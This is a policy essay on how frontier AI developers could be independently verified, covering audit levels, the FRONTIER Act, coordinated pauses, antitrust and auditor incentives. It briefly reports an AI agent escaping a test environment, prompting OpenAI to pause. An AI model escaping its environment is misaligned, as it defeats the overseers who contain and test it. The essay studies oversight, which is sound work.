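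Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, each with its own depth of access. At the first level, the auditor spends a few weeks questioning several versions of a model remotely, can switch safety filters on and off, and sees a few internal documents.

At the second level, which takes months, the auditor also gets samples of training logs, records of computing use, detailed safety documents and interviews across departments. With these, the auditor can repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model under examination is the one customers use, but could still miss a secret training run or a determined effort to deceive.

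At the third level, auditors would stay for years and have access to every model's weights and training data, and to internal messages about safety. The fourth would add short-notice visits to data centres, records that nobody can alter undetected, and destructive tests on sample chips to check for tampering.

Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect intellectual property. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The second level therefore matters most for current legislation, and better confidentiality would help make it routine.

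### Confidentiality in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, gives the developer less control than PhRMA wanted, because an independent verification organization (IVO) is entitled to see whatever it reasonably needs. But the bill does not require a developer that restricts access to offer another way to answer the IVO's question. As the bill stands, the IVO could report the restriction or the government could sue, but the model would stay on sale in the meantime. Adding the chemical treaty's duty to offer an alternative would help, as would a quick way to settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation, and would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

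Under the bill, a developer must publish each regular IVO report within 30 days but may remove trade secrets, security details and some other material if it describes and justifies what it removed. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the Attorney General can see the full version. If a federal or state attorney general thinks the developer removed too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the developer's decision. This division is sensible because it lets a company protect its secrets from competitors without hiding them from the regulator.

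There are some gaps:

- The bill exempts IVO reports and supporting materials from federal freedom of information requests, but that clause does not cover the annual compliance audits. Those would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets.
- State attorneys general can ask to receive IVO reports. The bill is unclear about whether they would get the full versions, and the federal exemption would not block a request under a state's own public records law.
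- The bill sets no specific penalty for an IVO that leaks. The government could revoke its licence if it broke its duties, and the developer could probably sue it, but a small IVO could never pay for a stolen frontier model.

The bill's immunity clause makes the last gap worse for everyone else. If thieves stole a model's weights from a careless IVO and used them in a catastrophic attack, the victims could not sue the IVO for negligence. Congress could exclude from the immunity any losses caused by poor security, and the government could require IVOs to pass a security inspection before they handle any weights.

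### Protections that exist and protections that need work

Many of the protections a second-level audit needs are already ordinary business practice. Companies planning a merger let a "clean team" read a competitor's secrets and keep its members away from decisions in which they could use them. A developer can do the same with auditors, give them monitored laptops, make them read sensitive papers on its premises, and divide the work so that no one person learns everything. It can also bar them by contract from joining a competitor for a period after the audit. None of this needs new technology, but it needs enough qualified people. An auditor who works for several developers will also find it hard to forget what they learned at the previous one.

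Protecting the weights while giving the auditor deeper access takes more technical work. One approach is to run the auditor's tests on the developer's model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, so that neither side can copy the other's material. This protects the model from theft and keeps the developer from learning the test questions and training its model to pass them. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. As of January 2026, however, Brundage and colleagues reported tests only on small systems not in commercial use.

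Proving that a developer has no hidden models is harder still. An auditor would need to account for nearly all of the company's computing power, using records the company could not falsify. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could read the most sensitive documents and summarize them for the auditor. This would protect the documents well, but if the developer supplied the system, the auditor would have to trust the developer not to have influenced what the summary left out.

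Anthropic and OpenAI, the main American proponents of AI audits, both accept regular assessment if the assessors protect what they see, which is a form of managed access. Neither has taken PhRMA's position that inspections should happen only in response to an accusation. The companies that have stayed silent on the FRONTIER Act may be more worried about trade secrets, though none seems to have given that as its reason for not endorsing the bill.

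Trial audits could show whether inspections would expose trade secrets, and developers could begin them without waiting for Congress. A prospective IVO could carry out a full second-level audit at a volunteer company. A separate team, bound by the same confidentiality agreement, could then question the auditors, read their notes and try to reconstruct the company's training methods. If the team succeeded, the developer would know which records to protect before a real inspection. If several serious attempts failed, trade secrets would be a much weaker reason to refuse that level of access.

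## Assurance that competitors are bound too

Even if its secrets are safe, a developer may refuse to hold back because it thinks a competitor would take advantage. It might spend two extra months testing a model if every competitor did the same, but not alone. Such a developer needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that its competitors will keep to the same restraint.

A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs wants the rule to burden them more than itself, but a firm seeking assurance can accept an equal burden. If the government offered to pay competitors' compliance costs, a firm seeking assurance should welcome the offer, because its competitors would be more likely to comply, while a firm hoping to weaken them should object.

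### A race between two firms

Suppose two developers must each choose between holding back a risky model and racing to release it. The table shows what one of them earns.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 8 | 2 |
| Firm races | 10 | 4 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, racing earns the firm 2 more whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and each earns 4, although each would earn 8 if both held back.

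Now suppose a law punishes racing with a penalty F, and inspectors catch a firm that races with probability d. Racing alone then earns 10 − dF on average, so holding back is stable when

dF > 2

If the penalty is 5, inspectors have to catch more than 40 percent of cheats. If they catch only 30 percent, the expected penalty is 1.5 and both firms go back to racing. A penalty of 20 would deter cheating at any detection rate above 10 percent, so heavy fines look like a cheap substitute for good inspectors.

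But inspectors can also accuse an honest firm. If they wrongly punish a firm that held back with probability f, holding back earns 8 − fF. The penalty now has to meet two conditions:

(d − f)F > 2, so that cheating doesn't pay

fF < 4, so that joining is better than an open race

With a fine F of 20, a detection rate d of 0.5 and a false-positive rate f of 0.25, an honest firm loses 5 on average and is left with 3, so it would prefer no rule. A fine can meet both conditions only if f is less than two-thirds of d. If inspectors catch 30 percent of cheats and wrongly punish 25 percent of honest firms, no fine meets both.

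A third firm that the law doesn't cover can also undo the result. Suppose this firm always races, and takes L from each covered firm when both hold back. Holding back together then earns each covered firm 8 − L, which beats an open race only if L is below 4. If a covered firm that races alone still earns 10, cheating also becomes more tempting, and the expected penalty, dF, has to exceed 2 + L. At L = 3, the expected penalty must be above 5, even though holding back together earns each covered firm only 1 more than an open race.

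In many markets, firms can punish a rival that cheats by returning to full competition, without needing an inspector. That threat is weaker in AI if a few months' head start could decide who wins. The game also applies only if both firms prefer joint restraint to a race. A developer that expects to win, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, won't support a limit even if it is sure that others would comply.

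### Offers to be verified and offers to talk

Anthropic stated the condition almost exactly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The company wrote that if developers could verify one another's restraint, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as others near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to settle beforehand what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

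The offer did not oblige Anthropic to pause, because nobody had built a system that could verify a pause. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told Outlook Business that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", and connected the offer to the company's coming share sale.

Anthropic's later commitments are harder to dismiss. In September, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. These are outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before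 using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on Reuters. The difference between that and how long Anthropic waits without such a law gives a rough idea of how much more restraint it would accept if the law bound its rivals too. This may be an overestimate, since people often ask legislators for more than they expect to get.

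METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside assessment from the same month, shows how much competitors can learn from this kind of access. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competitors therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence. That may be enough, because they need to know whether Anthropic kept its promise, not how its research works. But evaluators give less assurance when a company invites them than when the law requires it to admit them.

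OpenAI has also held back alone. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for international tools to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to the signatories, no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The pauses count against the strongest version of this dilemma, since a lab can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced its delay, though one morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

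Two joint statements cover more companies but commit them to less. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google and Meta among the signers and reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

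The other statement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026).

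| Commitment in 2026 | What the companies offer | Who would check | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | To slow down or pause | A system that nobody has built | Yes |
| Anthropic, September | Continuing access for embedded evaluators | METR and other outsiders | No |
| White House accord, September | Controls, audits and board oversight | Internal and external auditors | No |
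| Paris Call, November | Some outside testing, incident alerts | Outside testers, where appropriate | No |
| OpenAI, November | To agree on common capability limits | Nobody named | Yes |

Anthropic's September commitment is the clearest offer to be verified. OpenAI's November proposal is mainly an offer to talk, though the company already supports compulsory audits. A company can withdraw from anything in the table, and Google and Meta could stay out of the Paris Call by not signing. A federal law would bind them without their consent, so a developer that wants assurance should prefer a law even to a well-written pledge.

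### A common limit and how to measure it

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, appeared on the same day as Amodei's announcement. Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

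OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs don't fall behind, which is the assurance condition. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal therefore leaves d and F in the game unspecified.

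The suggested measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, the first long stage of training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. Labs usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

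Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though he conceded that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI therefore gave something up by publishing them, which a general call for cooperation would not have required.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published its loss figures in return. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to work on shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit:

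- Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at one lab can't be compared with 0.8 at another.
- Loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.
- A limit on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks may be more dangerous.

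An outside body could solve the first problem by keeping a secret collection of recent code and text and scoring every lab's model on it. It would have to calculate the score per character, because labs split text into fragments differently. Solving the other two problems would also require testing the finished model. Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements, so he and Kaplan may not disagree much.

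A measure of ability would at least avoid a weakness of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that in a single training run, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The bill also counts later fine-tuning, which might bring some of these models above the threshold. But a competitor with efficient methods could still stay below it and become the uncovered third firm.

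Finding a secret model is harder than scoring a known one. A lab could submit a model that respects the limit while training a stronger one elsewhere. Even the second-level audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now could miss the stronger model, so d would be low for a lab that hid its cheating carefully. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its computing power and letting embedded evaluators monitor the figures. That would make a training run harder to hide, provided the figures are complete.

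### The antitrust obstacle

If the companies agreed on a limit among themselves, they might violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but ordinarily condemn an agreement to restrict output without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) argues that courts could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, since competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products. Safety might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from danger.

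The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. In the scheme Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops some of its work, other developers stop related work when they hear of the result, and all of them resume when adequate safeguards are in place. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, more if they all hire the same auditor to trigger pauses, and most if they sign a formal agreement. Unfortunately, the arrangements with more legal risk also provide more assurance that competitors will pause. Notification, verification and penalties keep developers from breaking a pause, but a plaintiff could also use them to prove that the developers had an illegal agreement.

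Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of work. Companies can share research on safeguards without restricting anyone's output, but a joint promise to slow down is much riskier legally. Amodei's September essay described only "some forms of coordination" as legally challenging.

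On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The claim looks weak if it rests only on similar public statements, because the subscribers have to prove that the companies agreed. But even a weak case can take years, and a company that loses pays three times the damages. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials had promised not to. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

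A legal duty avoids most of this antitrust risk. If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified level of danger, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors. The companies could also ask for the law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that would hurt competitors. That protection would not cover a private deal to slow down until the law passed. Because antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary pause, it gives a developer that wants assurance another reason to support binding verification.

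### Competitors outside American law

In the game, a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights and has no presence in the United States is almost certain to be detected (d is close to 1), because everyone can see the release, but it faces almost no penalty (F is close to zero). Cutting off trade with outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol did, works better for refrigerant than for published weights, which anyone can copy.

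Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning also applies to downloaded models, wherever they come from, because users could train them further and push them past a limit they were within when released.

How much these competitors matter depends on what the law requires. Suppose American developers lead by six months and a rule delays each new generation of their models by one month. A Chinese developer that keeps to its old schedule would catch up after six generations. But an annual audit that runs alongside normal work causes hardly any delay, so L is small and American developers can accept it without any promise from China.

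Restraint in the United States may also slow Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to exploit. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers train on the answers of American models or copy published methods, but it doesn't apply to their own discoveries. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to get closer to today's frontier in any case.

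An agreement with China could reduce the problem, but the two governments have agreed on little that anyone could verify. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel might reduce false accusations by letting each government ask the other about a suspicious event before assigning blame.

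Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government has announced a capability limit for its developers or a right to inspect the other country's developers. The United States could first offer to open its own developers to international inspectors, as it and Britain did with their nuclear plants, but China would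 still have to decide whether to admit inspectors.

The lack of assurance that Chinese competitors will be bound limits how strict a rule American developers will support, but it hasn't stopped them from supporting inspection. In March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition as a reason to override state rules. By 2026 it and Anthropic were both backing compulsory audits in Illinois, although China had promised nothing in return and its models were getting closer. Amodei's September plan follows the same pattern. It would embed evaluators at Anthropic immediately, limit the rate of progress through coordination among democracies, and seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed an American speed limit before any such agreement existed, but still called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian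 states might build powerful AI first.

Congress could make a longer wait easier to accept by tying its length to the size of the American lead. The law might require developers to wait 60 days between finishing a model and using it to improve the next, and let the government shorten the wait if tests showed that a foreign model was within a few months of the best American ones. Developers would then have reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so government testers should measure the lead themselves. They can download and test the Chinese models that matter most here, but they would have to estimate the strength of any that Chinese developers keep private.

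## Whether rules backed by leading firms verify what matters

A developer that supports inspection because it wants assurance about its competitors needs inspectors who can catch cheating, while one that supports it for another reason, such as heading off a stricter law, may prefer inspectors who find little.

In the running example, a firm that sees a one-in-four chance of a stricter rule will support an inspection only if it costs the firm less than 10. If legislators propose an inspection that would cost 15, they have to cut the cost by more than 5 to win the firm's support. They might cut duplicate paperwork, at no loss to the public, or they might cut unannounced visits, which may be the only part of the inspection likely to find anything.

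Leading firms have won some cuts that left inspection in place and others that weakened inspection itself. In the chemical weapons treaty, manufacturers got high thresholds and a short reporting form but still had to admit inspectors. In 1890, the Chicago packers got a meat inspection law so light that Germany refused to accept it. Judging a rule by who supports it therefore requires knowing what the supporters had removed.

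### Following a plan and having a good plan

An inspector can check whether a firm did what its safety plan promised, or whether the plan is good enough to prevent harm. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the first check to glancing at a student's essay to see that it is complete and on topic, and the second to judging the essay's arguments.

Suppose a developer promises in its plan to ask each new model 200 questions about making biological weapons, and to release the model only if it answers fewer than 20 percent correctly. The latest model gets 24 right, or 12 percent, and the company releases it. An auditor confirms that the company asked every question, marked the answers honestly and stayed under its limit. A second assessor notices that the company tested the model without internet access or software tools, although customers get both. With both, the model answers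 110 questions correctly, or 55 percent, so the company fails the second check even though it passed the first without lying.

This example illustrates a technical point OpenAI made in a May 2026 guide to outside evaluations, that a model's abilities depend partly on the tools, memory and computing budget available to it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares testing a model alone to "crash-testing the engine, not the car".

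Checking only whether a firm followed its plan also rewards modest promises. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine fails the audit, while one that promises two and runs both passes. The FRONTIER Act would limit this problem by setting minimum requirements for plans, but only the largest developers would need an outsider to judge whether their plans were adequate. A middle-tier developer could still pass its audit by promising little.

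Compliance checks are still worth having because they catch broken promises, and two competent auditors will usually agree on the result. It is harder to judge whether safeguards are adequate, as Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a comparison of seven American security regimes for the research organisation RAND. When rules let firms choose their own safeguards, someone has to review each firm's plan, but reviewers differ on how much security is enough, and reviewing thousands of plans takes a large staff. Reviewers of frontier AI plans would have the same disagreements but need fewer staff, because there are only a handful of plans.

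Either check is better than taking a firm's word. The Defense Department once let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

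The best evidence on how to get honest reports from private auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 it has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. On paper, the system had sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could decertify auditors for false reports, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row.

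The audit system still worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, usually less than it cost to take the required samples, so auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for new rules, which lasted two years:

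- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

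Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7 percent of those plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5 percent under the new rules.

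Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The reform therefore changed what existing auditors found it worthwhile to report, rather than only attracting honest auditors.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants under the old rules. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

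However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, because an honest report of their pollution was likely to lead to a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70 percent when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

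Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate the reforms' benefits at $7,300 per plant and their costs at $1,300.

### From hundreds of factories to a handful of developers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 participating audit firms. Frontier AI has a few large developers and not many people who can audit them, some of whom used to work for those developers. If there are four qualified verifiers and two have a conflict of interest with a given developer, random assignment can only choose between the other two.

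An AI auditor also needs longer to learn a client's systems than a pollution auditor needs to sample a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complicated industries, and a three-year term might suit AI. The auditor would have time to understand the company, and the company still couldn't dismiss the auditor for a bad report.

Repeating an auditor's work is harder in AI. Testers can check a pollution reading by taking a second one, but whether a safety plan is adequate is a matter of judgment. Government testers could still repeat parts of an assessment, such as a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. They could also adapt an idea from the economist David Rahman, whom Duflo and colleagues cite. In his version, an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. The government might give every verifier a model with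 a hidden flaw and see which ones find it.

AI verifiers probably won't make up data as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done. They are more likely to be lenient on close calls, so a similar reform might improve AI reports less. It might also change developers' behaviour less, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced sets no fine for ignoring a verifier's recommendations, whereas Gujarat's dirtiest plants risked losing their electricity.

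### Who should choose and pay the verifier

Weil argues that developers should not hire their own verifiers, and compares the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers (IVOs) to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies issuing securities could choose the agency that would rate them most generously, so the agencies had reason to be lenient. A developer could likewise choose the most lenient IVO.

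Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. How well that threat works depends on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose each client is worth $10 million in future profit, and a harsh report has an even chance of losing the client. Harshness then costs the verifier $5 million on average. If the government detects a lenient report with probability r and revokes the licence, a verifier with three clients loses $30 million, so leniency pays when

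30r < 5

Leniency is then profitable if the government would detect it less than one time in six. For a verifier with only one client, it is profitable if the government would detect it less than half the time. Because there are so few large developers, many IVOs may have only one or two clients, so the threat of losing a licence would be weakest in such a market. If an agency assigned the verifiers, a harsh report would not lose them business, and even a small risk of detection could keep them honest.

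King expects reputation to help because no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer may also not want one known to be thorough, and thorough work is often slow.

The main alternatives fix different parts of the problem.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Quick to start; the developer can pick someone who knows its systems | A harsh verifier may lose the client |
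| Random assignment | The developer can't shop for leniency | Few verifiers are both qualified and free of conflicts |
| Pooled fund | The developer can't withhold or cut the fee | The developer can still shop if it makes the choice |
| Government evaluators | They have no client to lose | Politicians control their budget and powers |
| Verifiers backed by insurers | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | An insurer can't pay for the largest disasters |

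Random assignment and pooled funds work best together. If the developer and an assigned verifier still had to negotiate the fee, the verifier could demand a high price for a favorable report, or the developer could offer too little for proper work. Anthropic's June framework includes random assignment in high-stakes cases and, according to Fathom, pooled funding. OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom, which is not neutral, considers the blueprint the weakest of the plans it compared.

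**Expertise and speed.** Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than the companies do and write rules too slowly. King likes the FRONTIER Act because it keeps technical standards out of the statute and could attract former AI engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes. These are good reasons to use private experts, but an agency could assign the same experts instead of letting the developer choose them.

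**Government capacity.** Checking a sample of private verifiers' work takes far fewer people than doing all of it. Weil therefore overstates the problem in seeing a paradox in government oversight of verifiers, namely that a government with the expertise to second-guess them would have little need for them. Gujarat's reform repeated only a fifth of the readings. If five developers each received two IVO reports a year, repeating a fifth of them would mean two repeat assessments a year.

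The government already has some of the necessary staff. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models, and King wants Congress to invest heavily in its technical work without making it a regulator. An earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Mitch and colleagues suggest that government hackers, who already test defence contractors' security free of charge, could test AI laboratories' security by trying to break in.

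However, public inspectors can lose their budgets or their authority. At the federal office that enforces medical privacy rules, the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. In 2023 Congress let the security programme for high-risk chemical plants expire, so its inspectors could no longer enforce its rules.

Under Weil's plan for compulsory liability insurance, insurers would do the verifying. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, without judging which models were safe. Insurers could make coverage depend on the developer fixing specific problems, and would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights. Because insurers can't cover the most extreme disasters, Weil would also make them disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable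 for false ones, and keep public oversight of the largest risks. The FRONTIER Act is about those risks, so insurers could supplement its verifiers but probably not replace them.

### Capture and cooperation

Critics of industry-backed rules say companies support only rules they can shape. There is some evidence for this in the American electricity industry, whose reliability council, now called NERC, writes the cybersecurity standards for the power grid. Federal regulators approve and enforce them. In 2019 Congress's audit office found that these standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards body. Mitch and colleagues take this as a sign that industry may write weaker rules than government would.

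Keeping industry at a distance also has drawbacks. The Department of Homeland Security led the chemical plant programme, and by 2020 it had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Some plants found the guidance irrelevant. Mitch and colleagues also warn that firms with no sense of ownership may do the minimum needed to comply. Inspectors need firms' cooperation too, because they depend on staff to explain how a system works and volunteer information missing from the records.

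NERC is also an industry body that asked for binding rules. For years it ran a voluntary programme, and some utilities ignored its standards. A weak utility could destabilise the whole grid, so NERC asked Congress for the power to punish offenders. Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The utilities had real reason to want one another inspected, yet the standards NERC wrote still had gaps, which shows that a sincere wish for inspection doesn't guarantee a demanding standard.

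Neither side has the data on outcomes to settle the argument. Mitch and colleagues rate a government-enforced regime highest for AI security and voluntary certification by industry much lower, but they found too little public data to say which existing regimes had made firms more secure.

Firms can reasonably help design the tests if someone else decides what counts as passing. The chemical programme worked roughly this way. The government set 18 security goals, each plant proposed its own way to meet them, and officials judged whether the plan was good enough. Under OpenAI's blueprint, according to Fathom, CAISI would set only the audit method. That would standardise how verifiers measure risk without determining how much risk is too much.

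Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that critics objected in August 2026 to the government keeping its rules for testing advanced models private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the same arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Some test questions have to stay secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers, but the government can publish the pass mark and the penalties.

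### A test for endorsements

When a company endorses a verification bill, five questions help to show what its support is worth.

1. **Access:** Can the verifier test the model with the tools customers use and choose which internal records to read, or does the company select the evidence?
2. **Independence:** Can the company replace the verifier or cut its fee after a bad report?
3. **Standard:** Does the verifier judge whether the safety plan is good enough, and would the standard make any leading company change what it does now?
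4. **Failure:** Can the company keep selling the model after a bad report, and at what cost?
5. **Amendments:** Do the changes the company wants make the inspection cheaper, or do they make it less likely to find something?

OpenAI testified for the Illinois liability bill, SB 3444, which fails on the first question because it did not require any outside review. OpenAI's later support for audits matters much more, but its own blueprint is weak on independence and, according to Fathom, would give the government only an advisory role after a failure.

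When explaining a political donation, Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and "slow or block" dangerous models. The bill it circulated privately would use unlicensed evaluators and have a court decide whether to block a model, so it does worse than Anthropic's public position on the second and fourth questions.

The FRONTIER Act goes further than OpenAI's blueprint on both licensing verifiers and blocking models, and OpenAI has endorsed only parts of it. If OpenAI asks Congress to let developers use unlicensed auditors, or to make the emergency orders advisory, it will have endorsed mostly the principle of verification. If it asks only for stronger trade secret protection, or for one federal report in place of several state ones, Congress could agree and inspections could still uncover problems.
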